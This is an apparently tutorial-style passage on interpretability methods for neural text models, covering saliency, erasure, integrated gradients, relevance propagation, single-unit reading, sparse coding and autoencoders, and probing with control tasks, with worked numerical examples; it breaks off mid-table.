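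Li and colleagues also used t-SNE to plot the phrases. "Not good" and "not nice" were among the negative words, as expected, but "not bad" was also closer to the negative words than to the positive ones. Distances in a t-SNE plot can mislead, but the heatmaps showed the same asymmetry. Linguists have long described a similar asymmetry in English, where "good" is the neutral end of the scale (people ask how good a film is, not how bad). Li and colleagues conclude that the network captures subtle differences in how words combine, rather than applying one fixed transformation for "not".

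The asymmetry may have a simpler explanation. Suppose a network just adds up word scores, with +2 for "good", −2 for "bad" and −3 for "not", because "not" is common in bad reviews. "Not good" then scores −1 and "not bad" scores −5. Negative scores for both phrases rule out a network that flips the sign after "not", but not one that always lowers the score. A less negative score for "not bad" than for "bad" alone would be better evidence of subtlety.

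Longer sentences showed a second asymmetry. Adding "but it is too long" to "I like the movie" moved the sentence's vector towards the negative region, but adding a positive clause to "I hate the movie" hardly moved that sentence's vector. A score already close to its limit would produce this, unlike simple addition, because weak positive words could barely change the score.

Li and colleagues also followed the hidden state through two sentences of opposite sentiment, each with two clauses joined by "though". The difference between the sentences' hidden states shrank when the network read their last words, "interesting" and "boring". This suggests that the two clauses compete, rather than that the network uses "though" to make the second clause count towards the first one's sentiment. The hidden states differed in only a few of their 60 dimensions, because most stayed near zero throughout.

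### Gradient saliency

Heatmaps of hidden states don't give each word a score. For that, Li and colleagues borrowed a method from image recognition. Let $S_c(e)$ be the network's score for class $c$, as a function of the vector $e$ of one word, with the other words held fixed. This function is complicated, but near the word's actual vector $e_0$ a straight-line approximation is close:

$$S_c(e)\approx S_c(e_0)+w\cdot(e-e_0),\qquad w=\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e}\Big|_{e_0}$$

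Collecting the constant terms gives $w\cdot e+b$, which has the form of a linear classifier with weights $w$. Changing coordinate $j$ of the word vector by a small amount $\delta$ changes the score by about $w_j\delta$. The saliency of that coordinate is $|w_j|$. One backward pass, as in training, gives the saliency of every coordinate of every word.

Li and colleagues' heatmaps show the gradient of the loss rather than of the class score. That gradient shrinks for all words when the network assigns a high probability to the correct class, so the colours are better for comparing words within a sentence than between sentences. The heatmaps also use the gradient's absolute value, which discards the sign, so a word can have high saliency whether it supports the class or counts against it. Squaring the gradient discards the sign too. When Arras and colleagues used squared gradients to list the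 most relevant words for "very positive" in the whole test set, the top ten included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully".

### Three sentences about a film

Li and colleagues compared the three networks on sentences containing "hate".

For "I hate the movie", "hate" had the highest saliency in every network. It stood out least in the simple recurrent network and most in the bidirectional LSTM, where the other words had almost no saliency.

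All three networks gave the right answer for "I hate the movie that I saw last night". The simple network assigned too much saliency to irrelevant words, but "hate" still stood out even though seven or eight steps followed it.

The third sentence was "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In the LSTM, most of the saliency was in the first clause, and in the bidirectional LSTM, most was in "hate the movie" and "plot is interesting". In the simple recurrent network, nearly all of it was in the second clause, yet this network correctly classified the sentence as very negative.

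Li and colleagues tested whether the network had ignored the first clause and misread the second as negative. When they gave it only the second clause, "though the plot is interesting", it confidently classified it as positive. The negative classification of the full sentence therefore depended on the first clause, even though that clause had almost no saliency. Li and colleagues describe this as a limitation of the method, since a first derivative is only a rough approximation in a highly nonlinear network.

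### How a small gradient can hide a large effect

A network with one input shows what can go wrong. Let the score be $\tanh(3x)$, and let the input be $x=1$. The gradient is

$$3\,(1-\tanh^2 3)\approx0.03$$

so saliency is close to zero. But deleting the input, by setting $x$ to 0, lowers the score from 0.995 to 0. The input is responsible for the entire score, but the curve is so flat at $x=1$ that small changes make no difference. Saliency measures what would happen if "hate" were slightly more or less hateful, which can be very different from what would happen if it were absent.

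Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common variant that keeps the sign, doesn't help here, because 0.03 × 1 is still 0.03.

Recurrent networks can make the problem worse. For example, suppose a hidden unit updates itself by $h_t=\tanh(3h_{t-1})$ while irrelevant words go by. If "hate" has pushed the unit to 0.995, it stays there indefinitely, so the word's effect on the unit doesn't fade. But each step multiplies the gradient by about 0.03, so after four more words the gradient is less than a millionth of its original size. We don't know whether this happened in Li and colleagues' network, but it would explain how a clause could determine the answer and have almost no saliency.

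The same caution applies to measuring memory with gradients. *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis* (Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues, 2018) computed how strongly an LSTM language model's cell state responds to each earlier word vector. Much of the response to a word was gone after about five words, though some remained after more than 20. Gradients are more reliable for an LSTM's cell than for a simple recurrent unit because the cell keeps its old content by multiplying it by the forget gate, so along this direct path the gradient equals the fraction that remains. Verwimp and colleagues also found that pronouns had the largest effect on the cell state, followed by nouns. When they used word vectors trained separately on a larger text, pronouns stayed first but nouns fell to last.

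### Measuring how unusual a word's vector is

Li and colleagues offer a second measure that needs no gradient. It averages the word vectors in a sentence and scores each word by its squared distance from that average. For coordinate $j$ of word $i$ in a sentence of $N$ words, the score is

$$\Big(e_{ij}-\frac1N\sum_{i'}e_{i'j}\Big)^2$$

Suppose the words in "I hate the movie" have the values 0, −1.6, 0 and 0.4 in one coordinate. Their average is −0.3, so their scores are 0.09, 1.69, 0.09 and 0.49, and "hate" has the highest score.

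The measure relies on sentiment training pushing the vectors of useful words away from the rest, so it only works if training has adjusted the word vectors for the task. It highlighted the sentiment words in the paper's examples, but it uses only the input vectors, not what the network does with them. Reordering the words would leave every score unchanged, so the measure can't show how "not" affects "good".

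### Erasing words and dimensions

The test of "though the plot is interesting" was already a deletion experiment. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, turned deletion into a general method. Let $L$ be the loss on a sentence, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label, and $L_{\neg w}$ the loss after erasing word $w$. The word's importance is the relative increase,

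$$I(w)=\frac{L_{\neg w}-L}{L}$$

averaged over the sentences that contain it. (The published formula subtracts in the opposite order, but this order fits the scores in the paper, where important words are positive.)

Erasing "greatest" had a score of 9.5 in a bidirectional LSTM, compared with 5.6 in an ordinary LSTM and 0.7 in a simple recurrent network. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky suggest that gates make LSTMs better at focusing on sentiment words. However, the score also depends on how confident the network was before the word was erased. A drop in the probability of the right label from 0.90 to 0.50 gives a score of 5.6, while a drop from 0.99 to 0.50 gives 68, although the network ends up equally uncertain. The LSTMs' higher scores may therefore be partly due to greater confidence.

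A negative score means the network does better without the word, so negative scores are useful for finding errors. "Revelatory" scored −0.90 in a review that began with "flat, but", so erasing it removed 90% of the loss. "Skip" in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" and "enjoying" in "i should be enjoying this" also had negative scores. In each case, the word's usual sentiment was wrong for the sentence.

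Erasure also works on single dimensions of the word vectors. In networks that used GloVe vectors for tasks such as labelling parts of speech, dimension 31 dominated nearly every task. When the researchers removed it and retrained, dimension 26 became dominant. When they removed both and retrained again, performance did not drop. Both dimensions were correlated with word frequency, and the networks could evidently rely on other dimensions instead. Erasure therefore shows which parts of the input a trained network depends on, but not whether the task requires them.

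Erasing one word at a time can miss words that duplicate each other. If the score is $\tanh(3x_1+3x_2)$ and both inputs are 1, erasing either lowers the score by only 0.005, while erasing both lowers it by 1. The same could happen with a review that calls a film "awful" and "terrible". One remedy is to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the network's prediction. Checking every combination takes too long, so Li, Monroe and Jurafsky trained a second network to choose the words and rewarded it for changing the prediction with few deletions. On hotel reviews, the second network often picked out phrases about the feature in question, such as the rooms or the service, but when the network being analyzed was an LSTM, it sometimes deleted passages about other features too.

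Removing a word may also leave a sentence unlike anything in the training data. The score might then change because the input is strange, even if the word was unimportant. This is less of a problem for the treebank networks because they were trained on phrases as well as full sentences. The test that leaves "Though the plot is interesting" is more convincing than one that leaves "I the movie", because the first is a natural fragment.

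### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, keep the gradient but compute it at many points. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral input $x'$, called the baseline, and moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$. The score for coordinate $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

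where $F$ is the network's output. For $\tanh(3x)$ with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 3 at the start of the path and 0.03 at the end, and the integral is exactly 0.995. In the example with two duplicate words, each gets 0.5.

The scores always add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points, and completeness provides a way to check whether there are enough. With five evenly spaced points ending at the input, the sum for $\tanh(3x)$ is only 0.70, which is less than $F(x)-F(x')$, so five are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 points, and up to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system.

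They used the method on a network that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. The method showed that the network correctly linked "how many" to numerical answers, but also linked the name "charles" to yes-or-no questions.

The weak point of integrated gradients is the baseline. Changing the baseline for $\tanh(3x)$ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the input's score from 0.995 to 0.09, even though the network and the input stay the same. A black picture is a fairly natural baseline for an image, but no word represents the absence of input. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros for text. They acknowledge that this isn't a valid input, but argue that it is a reasonable limit because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. The points on the path from the baseline to the input aren't words either, so integrated gradients still relies on unnatural inputs.

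Reasonable methods can divide the credit differently even when they use the same baseline. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one along the whole path from the baseline. Shapley values average each input's effect over the orders in which the inputs could be added, and they give each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

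### Testing the scores on the same LSTM

A good score should predict which words matter when someone removes them. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, tested this on the bidirectional LSTM that Li and colleagues had released. They took 1,849 sentences of at least ten words and removed up to three words from each. For correctly classified sentences, they removed the words with the highest scores first, which should reduce accuracy. For misclassified ones, they started with the lowest scores, which should remove the words that argue against the right answer and so raise accuracy. In this table, 0 is the effect of removing random words and 100 is the effect of choosing words by erasure:

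| Method | Correctly classified | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 97 | 49 |
| Erasure | 100 | 100 |

The gradient did worse than random on the misclassified sentences. Squared gradients can't be negative, so the lowest ones belong to words with hardly any effect, such as "the". Erasure has an unfair advantage because the test consists of erasing words.

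Layer-wise relevance propagation has no such advantage, yet it did nearly as well on the correctly classified sentences. It passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing it at each step in proportion to what each input contributed. At an LSTM gate, it assigns all the relevance to the content and none to the gate. Arras and colleagues used this method to return to the question of how words combine. In phrases like "not good" that the network classified as negative, the negation had an average score of 2.5 towards "negative" and the positive word had −1.4. In phrases like "very good", the intensifier had 1.1 and the sentiment word 4.5.

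The network still misclassified "it never fails to engage us". According to the scores, "fails" far outweighed "never", although the network handled "never engages us" correctly. This error resembles what would happen if the network were simply adding up the words' effects, which could also explain how it handled "not bad".

Erasure works well on film reviews but not on every task. Arras and colleagues trained 50 tiny LSTMs to subtract one number in a sequence from another, a task where the correct scores are known. Gradient × input assigned 98% of the total score to the two numbers that mattered, while erasure assigned them only 25%. This is probably because every training sequence contained two numbers, so the networks behaved unpredictably when erasure removed one.

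### What counts as a faithful score

Researchers call a score faithful if it reflects what the model uses, but they test this in different ways. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes three tests. Comprehensiveness measures how far the prediction falls when the top-scoring words are removed, and sufficiency measures how far it falls when only those words are kept. Completeness only requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for a baseline input. Integrated gradients passes the completeness test automatically, so passing it doesn't show whether the right words have the high scores.

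*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds a condition for unnatural inputs. The scores must predict the effect of a change, and training must have prepared the model for that kind of change. If a test replaces words with a mask, for example, training must have included masked text. Under this definition, erasure wouldn't be a valid test in the subtraction task.

Another approach is to replace the word with a plausible substitute instead of leaving a gap. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes such a method, ReAgent, in its comparison of six language models. The sentence stays natural, but the score depends on the substitute. Replacing "hate" with "love" would change the sentiment much more than replacing it with "dislike".

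Whether a scoring method looks faithful can depend on whether the test deletes words or substitutes others. *ICE* (2026) tested scores both ways and found that faithfulness ranged from 12.0% to 82.7% across languages. Gradient scores for GPT-2 reached about 66% in Hindi, while the paper calls a French result of 15.8% "anti-faithful". Substitution slightly raised the Hindi result for GPT-2 but lowered the one for Llama 3.1 to 35.1%. The paper attributes these differences to combinations of model, language, dataset and type of change, and doesn't rank the languages. A method that worked on English film reviews therefore needs to be tested again for each new model and type of text.

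In some of these tests, integrated gradients finds a few decisive words but gives an incomplete account of the decision. *DMDIntel* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that removing the words integrated gradients ranked highest greatly reduced accuracy on a hate-speech dataset. But integrated gradients concentrated on explicitly toxic words and overlooked others that were essential in context.

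In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) found a similar split between how well a score predicts the direction of an effect and how well it predicts its size. They studied sentiment in GPT-2 Small, scoring internal features of the model instead of words. They compared SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, with integrated gradients and gradient × input, and compared all three with the measured effect of removing or strengthening each feature. Scores computed for each example predicted the direction of a feature's effect better than averaged scores did. Their apparent advantage in predicting its size came from which features were active in the example, not from a better ranking of the features' effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that importance and direction need separate tests, and that agreement between scoring methods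 cannot replace changing the model and measuring the result.

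## Reading single units and sparse features

Some individual units in a trained network seem to represent something recognizable. For instance, one unit's activation rises inside quotation marks, and another's falls as a review turns negative. People usually find such units by reading the passages where a unit is most active, which is a good way to guess what the unit represents but a poor way to test that guess.

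### Testing a guess about a unit

1. Run a large text through the network and record the unit's activation at every word.
2. Rank the words by activation and read the top 20 with some context. Read the bottom 20 too, because a unit can also respond with strongly negative values.
3. Read a sample from the whole range, such as five passages from each tenth of it.
4. Write down a guess that someone else could apply without seeing the activations, such as "the word is inside quotation marks".
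5. Choose a threshold for the activation and score the guess on new text.

The score has two parts, precision and recall. Precision is the share of words above the threshold that fit the guess, and recall is the share of words fitting the guess that are above the threshold. Suppose 600 of 10,000 new words are inside quotation marks, and the unit is above its threshold at 200 words, 150 of them in quotations. Its precision is 75%, compared with 6% for words picked at random, so its activity is clearly related to quotations. But its recall is only 25%. It may respond only to the first few words of a quotation, for example. The top examples can't show this because they leave out the quotations where the unit stayed below its threshold.

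LSTMVis, a tool by Strobelt and colleagues, has a phrase search that can help you choose which units to read in a network with hundreds of them.

### Cells for quotation marks and a unit for sentiment

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux kernel's source code. They then coloured each character by the value of a single memory cell. One cell started high on each new line and fell steadily until the line break, so it tracked the line's length. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the brackets after an "if".

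The quotation cell kept its value for about 230 characters, although training sent the error signal back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suspect that such cells develop on short passages and then also work on longer ones. Their examples show that readable cells exist, but not how common they are. The LSTM also did better than a model limited to the previous 20 characters on special characters that depend on text further back, which is separate evidence that the networks used long-range information.

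In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) describe a unit that tracks a more abstract property, sentiment. They trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte (in English, usually one character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. When they trained a linear sentiment classifier on the network's final cell values, they noticed that one unit contributed far more than the others. A cut-off on that unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

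The small gap shows that the other 4,095 units add little information about sentiment beyond what this one unit provides. Radford and colleagues take this to mean that the unit contains almost all the network's information about sentiment, but some of the other units could duplicate that information. Training a classifier on only those other units would show whether they do.

They also fixed the unit's value while the network generated text. With the value at 1, the network produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced complaints about "a waste of time and money", though the negative reviews sometimes included positive sentences. This shows that the unit affects the output, which reading examples can't establish.

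Neither network works with whole words, so their units are weak evidence about what a word-level network would learn. A quotation of 230 characters is only about 40 words long, so a word-level network has to remember that the quotation is open for far fewer steps. If preprocessing removes line breaks, no unit can learn to track position within a line. A word-level network can store the sentiment of "terrible" in the word's vector, whereas a byte-level network has to assemble the word from eight letters. In the word-level LSTM that Strobelt and colleagues studied, interpretable units were rare apart from those for punctuation, though other researchers have found word-level units that track singular and plural.

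### Why most units are hard to read

One reason is that a network can often spread the same information over its units in many ways. Suppose one unit is high for plural words and another for past-tense words. Rotating the space by 45° replaces them with

$$u_1=\frac{\text{plural}-\text{past}}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{\text{plural}+\text{past}}{\sqrt2}$$

Each new unit responds to both properties, so neither has a simple description. But if the next step multiplies the state $h$ by a matrix $W$, a matching change to $W$ cancels the rotation $Q$:

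$$(hQ)(Q^\top W)=hW$$

The output is the same, so training doesn't favor the readable version. Skip-gram's representations can also change in this way without changing the output, but an LSTM's gates restrict which changes are possible.

The other reason is that a network may represent more features than it has units. A feature here means a property that the network represents by a direction, such as "is about cooking". Two units are enough for three features if their directions are 120° apart:

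| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

When only one feature is present, the state's dot product is 1 with that feature's direction and −0.5 with the other two, so a later layer can easily identify it. But unit 1 responds to all three features, and no rotation can give each feature its own unit. Researchers call such units polysemantic. Sharing units causes confusion when features occur together. B and C add up to (−1, 0), the exact opposite of A, and all three add up to zero. Sharing therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, such as most topics. The confusion is much milder in a space of 300 dimensions, which has room for thousands of nearly perpendicular directions.

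### One direction, three apparent meanings

A unit may not represent what its top examples suggest, even when they share a clear pattern. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ranked sentences by the activation of neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. In questions from Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of song titles. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who looked at only one of these datasets would have found a convincing meaning for the neuron, but that meaning would have been different for each dataset.

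To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected sets of ten sentences and had two people look for a pattern in each. The annotators did not know whether a set contained top examples or random sentences. The table gives the share of sets in which both found a pattern:

| Ten sentences from | Sets | Both found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| the top of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| the top of a random direction | 33 | 82% |
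| random choice | 29 | 14% |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. We would expect this if individual neurons in this layer have no special role, but it also means a clear pattern is poor evidence that a direction is meaningful. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's space, so the sentences furthest along any given direction differ in kind from one dataset to another. Second, similar sentences sit close together within a region, so the ten furthest sentences often come from one small cluster and share a topic, whatever the direction. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found about one pattern for every two directions, while another found more than one per direction.

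Some directions did keep their meaning across datasets. The researchers divided each dataset into five groups by activation and counted how often a given word appeared in each group. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily through the five groups in all four datasets. If the groups were ordered at random, the chance of a steady trend would be 1 in 60 for one dataset and about 1 in 13 million for four independent datasets. Common words like "can", "is" and "was" had the most such trends. This test used the whole range of activations, whereas the misleading patterns came from the extreme end.

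*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion, because it studies neurons linked to predicting a particular next token and draws its examples from a mixed collection of text. It concedes that the illusion could still arise if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

### Writing a vector as a few dictionary entries

Sparse coding doesn't assume that features line up with units. It looks for a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the space has dimensions, such that a few of them add up to each word's vector. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, choose the dictionary $D$ and the coefficients $a_i$ for each word vector $x_i$ to minimise

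$$\sum_i\Big(\lVert x_i-Da_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert a_i\rVert_1\Big)+\tau\lVert D\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding the vectors. The second adds up the absolute values of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The third keeps the dictionary entries short, because otherwise the method could shrink every coefficient and lengthen the entries to match.

For a small example with a fixed dictionary, take the entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the vector (1.2, 1.6). Two ways of writing it are exact:

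$$(1.2,\,1.6)=1.2\,(1,0)+1.6\,(0,1)=2\,(0.6,0.8)$$

The coefficients add up to 2.8 in the first and 2 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the single entry. The penalty also shrinks the coefficient a little, so rebuilt vectors are never quite right. With $\lambda=0.2$, the best value is 1.9, where the error is 0.01 and the penalty 0.38. The total is 0.39, compared with 0.40 for the exact answer.

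In 2012, Murphy and colleagues used a sparse method to factorise a table of word co-occurrences, allowing only positive coefficients. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues argue in *SPINE* (2017) that positive coefficients match how people describe things. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its large bridges, but not its lack of a Statue of Liberty. Faruqui and colleagues applied sparse coding to word vectors that had already been trained, turning 300-dimensional GloVe vectors into 3,000-dimensional ones. On average, 91% of the entries were zero, which still left about 270 active entries per word, far too many to read as a description.

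In *Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020), an average word has about 20 active entries, and each entry comes with a name because the dictionary consists of 3,000 ordinary words' vectors plus 11 directions for grammar. The largest word terms for "carbon" are

$$\text{carbon}\approx0.79\,\text{nitrogen}+0.30\,\text{fossil}+0.13\,\text{wood}+0.11\,\text{global}+\dots$$

The names can mislead, however. A classifier for film reviews gave "shall" a large positive weight. The weight makes more sense given the words that score highest on that entry, such as "henceforth", "herein" and "hereby". Templeton suggests that the entry represents a formal, old-fashioned tone, which angry internet comments seldom have. The short equations also lose a lot of information. Accuracy on analogies fell from 88% with the original vectors to 20% with the sparse ones.

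### Recovering a word's senses

The "seal" example earlier treated a word's vector as a weighted sum of its senses. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, derive this from a version of the random-walk model, weighting each sense by its share of the word's occurrences. To test it, they chose ten random pairs of words, replaced both words of each pair with a single made-up word throughout Wikipedia, and trained vectors for the made-up words. The average cosine between these vectors and the predicted sums was about 0.9, and it stayed above 0.7 when made-up words replaced about 90% of the vocabulary.

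The prediction alone doesn't separate the senses of a real word, because a vector is the sum of other vectors in endlessly many ways. Sparse coding narrows the choice by making all words share one dictionary. Arora and colleagues used about 2,000 entries and allowed each word at most five. For "tie", the words nearest to its five entries were:

- trousers, blouse, waistcoat
- season, teams, winning
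- scoreline, goalless, equaliser
- wires, cables, wiring
- operatic, soprano, mezzo

The last is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues say that the last entry or two often are.

They tested the method with a "police lineup". The method received a word with several meanings and 20 lists of related words, only some of which described true senses of the word. When it picked four lists per word, its precision was 65% and its recall 75%, similar to non-native English speakers. Because the dictionary's 2,000 entries are too few to distinguish every sense, the scoring also used the full word vectors, so the result doesn't measure the dictionary alone.

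### The word-intrusion test

Researchers borrowed the word-intrusion test from earlier work on topic models to measure whether people can make sense of a dimension. The experimenter takes the four highest-ranked words on a dimension, adds an intruder from the lower half of the ranking and shuffles them. In one of Faruqui and colleagues' examples, the intruder in *naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity* is "identity". If people can't see what the other four words have in common, they will pick the intruder about 20% of the time, by chance.

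| Study | Vectors | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | original | 57% |
| Faruqui and colleagues | sparse | 71% |
| Templeton | original (FastText) | 31% |
| Templeton | sparse, Faruqui and colleagues' method | 77% |
| Templeton | sparse, word dictionary | 80% |
| Templeton | same, with the entry's name as a hint | 84% |

Sparse vectors did better in both studies. The two studies' scores for the original vectors aren't comparable, because the studies used different vectors and Faruqui and colleagues tested the dimensions with the largest variance, while Templeton chose dimensions at random.

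The test has the same weakness as reading top examples, because it covers only the top four words of a dimension. A dimension can pass if those four words are about the sea, even if the words just below them are unrelated. Passing also doesn't show that a network uses the dimension.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse coding solves a separate optimisation problem for every vector. A sparse autoencoder instead trains a small network to produce the coefficients in one step:

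$$z=f(xW_e+b_e),\qquad \hat x=zW_o+b_o$$

The encoder turns the input $x$ into a long list $z$ that is mostly zeros, and the decoder rebuilds the input from $z$. The rows of $W_o$ are the dictionary entries. SPINE applied this method to GloVe and word2vec vectors with 1,000 entries. Its function $f$ keeps every value in $z$ between 0 and 1, and an added penalty of $z(1-z)$ pushes each value towards 0 or 1, so that an entry is clearly present or absent. For "remote", three of the strongest entries in the word2vec version covered both the distant place and the device. One had the top words "villages" and "hamlet", another had "mountainous" and "hilly", and the third had "button" and "keyboard".

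To apply an autoencoder to a language model, researchers only need to change its input to the model's internal vector at each token. The active entries then change with the context. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) recounts that researchers have scaled the method up to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Some hoped the method would eventually list every feature in a model, which might make it possible to check that the model never lies.

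### Are the features really the model's own?

If the features belong to the model rather than to the autoencoder, two autoencoders trained on the same vectors should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features one-to-one to maximize their average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. In the small model Pythia 160M, 42% of about 32,000 features were shared, compared with 30% of 131,000 in Llama 3 8B.

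Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Many of these features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar feature in another run responded to fragments inside longer words.

The readability scores come from a test similar to the precision and recall test. A program writes an explanation of each feature, and the score measures how well the explanation distinguishes 100 passages where the feature is active from 100 where it isn't. The average was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The equal split makes the task easier than it would be on real text. Suppose an explanation fits 90% of the active passages and wrongly fits 5% of the others. Its precision on the balanced set is 95%, but if the feature is active in only one passage in a thousand,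 its precision on ordinary text is below 2%.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up the space, not a complete list of the features a model uses. One run might divide animals into pets and wild animals, and another into mammals and birds, and both would be legitimate. Features can also interfere with one another. In work they cite, a feature for words starting with "L" failed to respond to "lion" because a more specific feature for that word responded instead. Such a feature could have high precision but poor recall. Their own results suggest that this interference is not the main reason runs differ. They suggest that runs may also differ because some of a model's features, like the circles of weekdays and months, aren't single directions, and each run approximates them with different straight lines.

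The disagreement between runs also depends on the autoencoder, which is the best reason not to read too much into the 30% figure. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and penalized absolute values as sparse coding does, found that over 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose mainly tested a newer design that keeps only the $k$ largest values in $z$. When they tried the older penalty, the overlap was greater. Longer training also increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Arora and colleagues, whose dictionary for word vectors had only 2,000 entries, also found substantial overlap between runs.

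A feature that appears in only one run can still be useful. If it passes a test on new text, it shows that the vectors contain some information. A missing feature shows very little, because the next run might find it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in the title of their paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

In the study of Pythia's output vectors described earlier, He and colleagues wanted to follow features through training. Separate dictionaries for each stage would have differed partly by chance, so they fitted one dictionary to all 32 saved stages at once. It explained between 81% and 92% of the variance, depending on the model, with about 1% to 2% of its features active for each token. Their evidence about word categories came from probes, not from this dictionary.

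## Probing for a property and choosing the right baseline

A plot can suggest that a network's vectors encode a property, such as a word's part of speech or a city's latitude, but testing this requires words that weren't in the plot. A probe is a simple model trained to predict the property from the vectors of some words and scored on others. A probe can score well for uninteresting reasons, so how to interpret its score depends heavily on the baseline the researcher compares it with.

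### Training and scoring a linear probe

1. Freeze the network, run each word or name through it and save the vector from one layer. These vectors are the rows of a table $A$.
2. Put the correct values, such as latitudes, in a second table $Y$.
3. Set some of the items aside for testing.
4. On the remaining items, find the weights $W$ that predict $Y$ best.
5. Apply those weights to the test items and score the predictions.

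The usual method for step 4 is ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights:

$$\hat W=\arg\min_W\ \lVert Y-AW\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2=(A^\top A+\lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

Suppose the vectors have one coordinate, with values of −1, 0 and 1 for three cities whose latitudes are 20° below average, average and 20° above. The formula gives a weight of $40/(2+\lambda)$, which is 20 with no penalty and 10 with $\lambda=2$. The penalty makes this fit worse, but with thousands of coordinates it keeps the probe from putting large weights on coordinates that match the training items' latitudes by chance. Researchers choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation within the training items, predicting each item from the others.

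Even a perfect fit means little without a test on held-out words, because a linear formula can reproduce arbitrary labels when there are no more words than dimensions.

Probes are usually scored by accuracy when they predict categories and often by $R^2$ when they predict numbers, as in the recent-word baseline for hidden states. $R^2$ is the share of the variance that the predictions explain. It is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse than that. The typical error is $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ times the spread of the true values, so it is 71% of the spread when $R^2$ is 0.5 and 32% when $R^2$ is 0.9.

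### Control tasks

A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, can find information that a linear one misses, but it can also learn more of the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), using ELMo, a language model built from bidirectional LSTMs. Their probes labelled each word of newspaper text with one of 45 parts of speech. Many words nearly always have the same label, so a probe that recognised each word and memorised its label would do well.

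For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same in every sentence. "Dog" might be a preposition throughout. These labels contain no grammar, so a probe can only memorise them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
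|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real labels and 21.6 points better at memorising nonsense labels, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which randomly zeroes some values during training, was then the most popular way to limit probes, but it did not reliably help. Smaller hidden layers and penalties on the weights helped at the right settings.

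Flexible probes are still useful. When the task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, the small networks remained the most accurate even with settings chosen for selectivity, so simpler probes may miss some information about sentence structure.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best:

| Linear probe on | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
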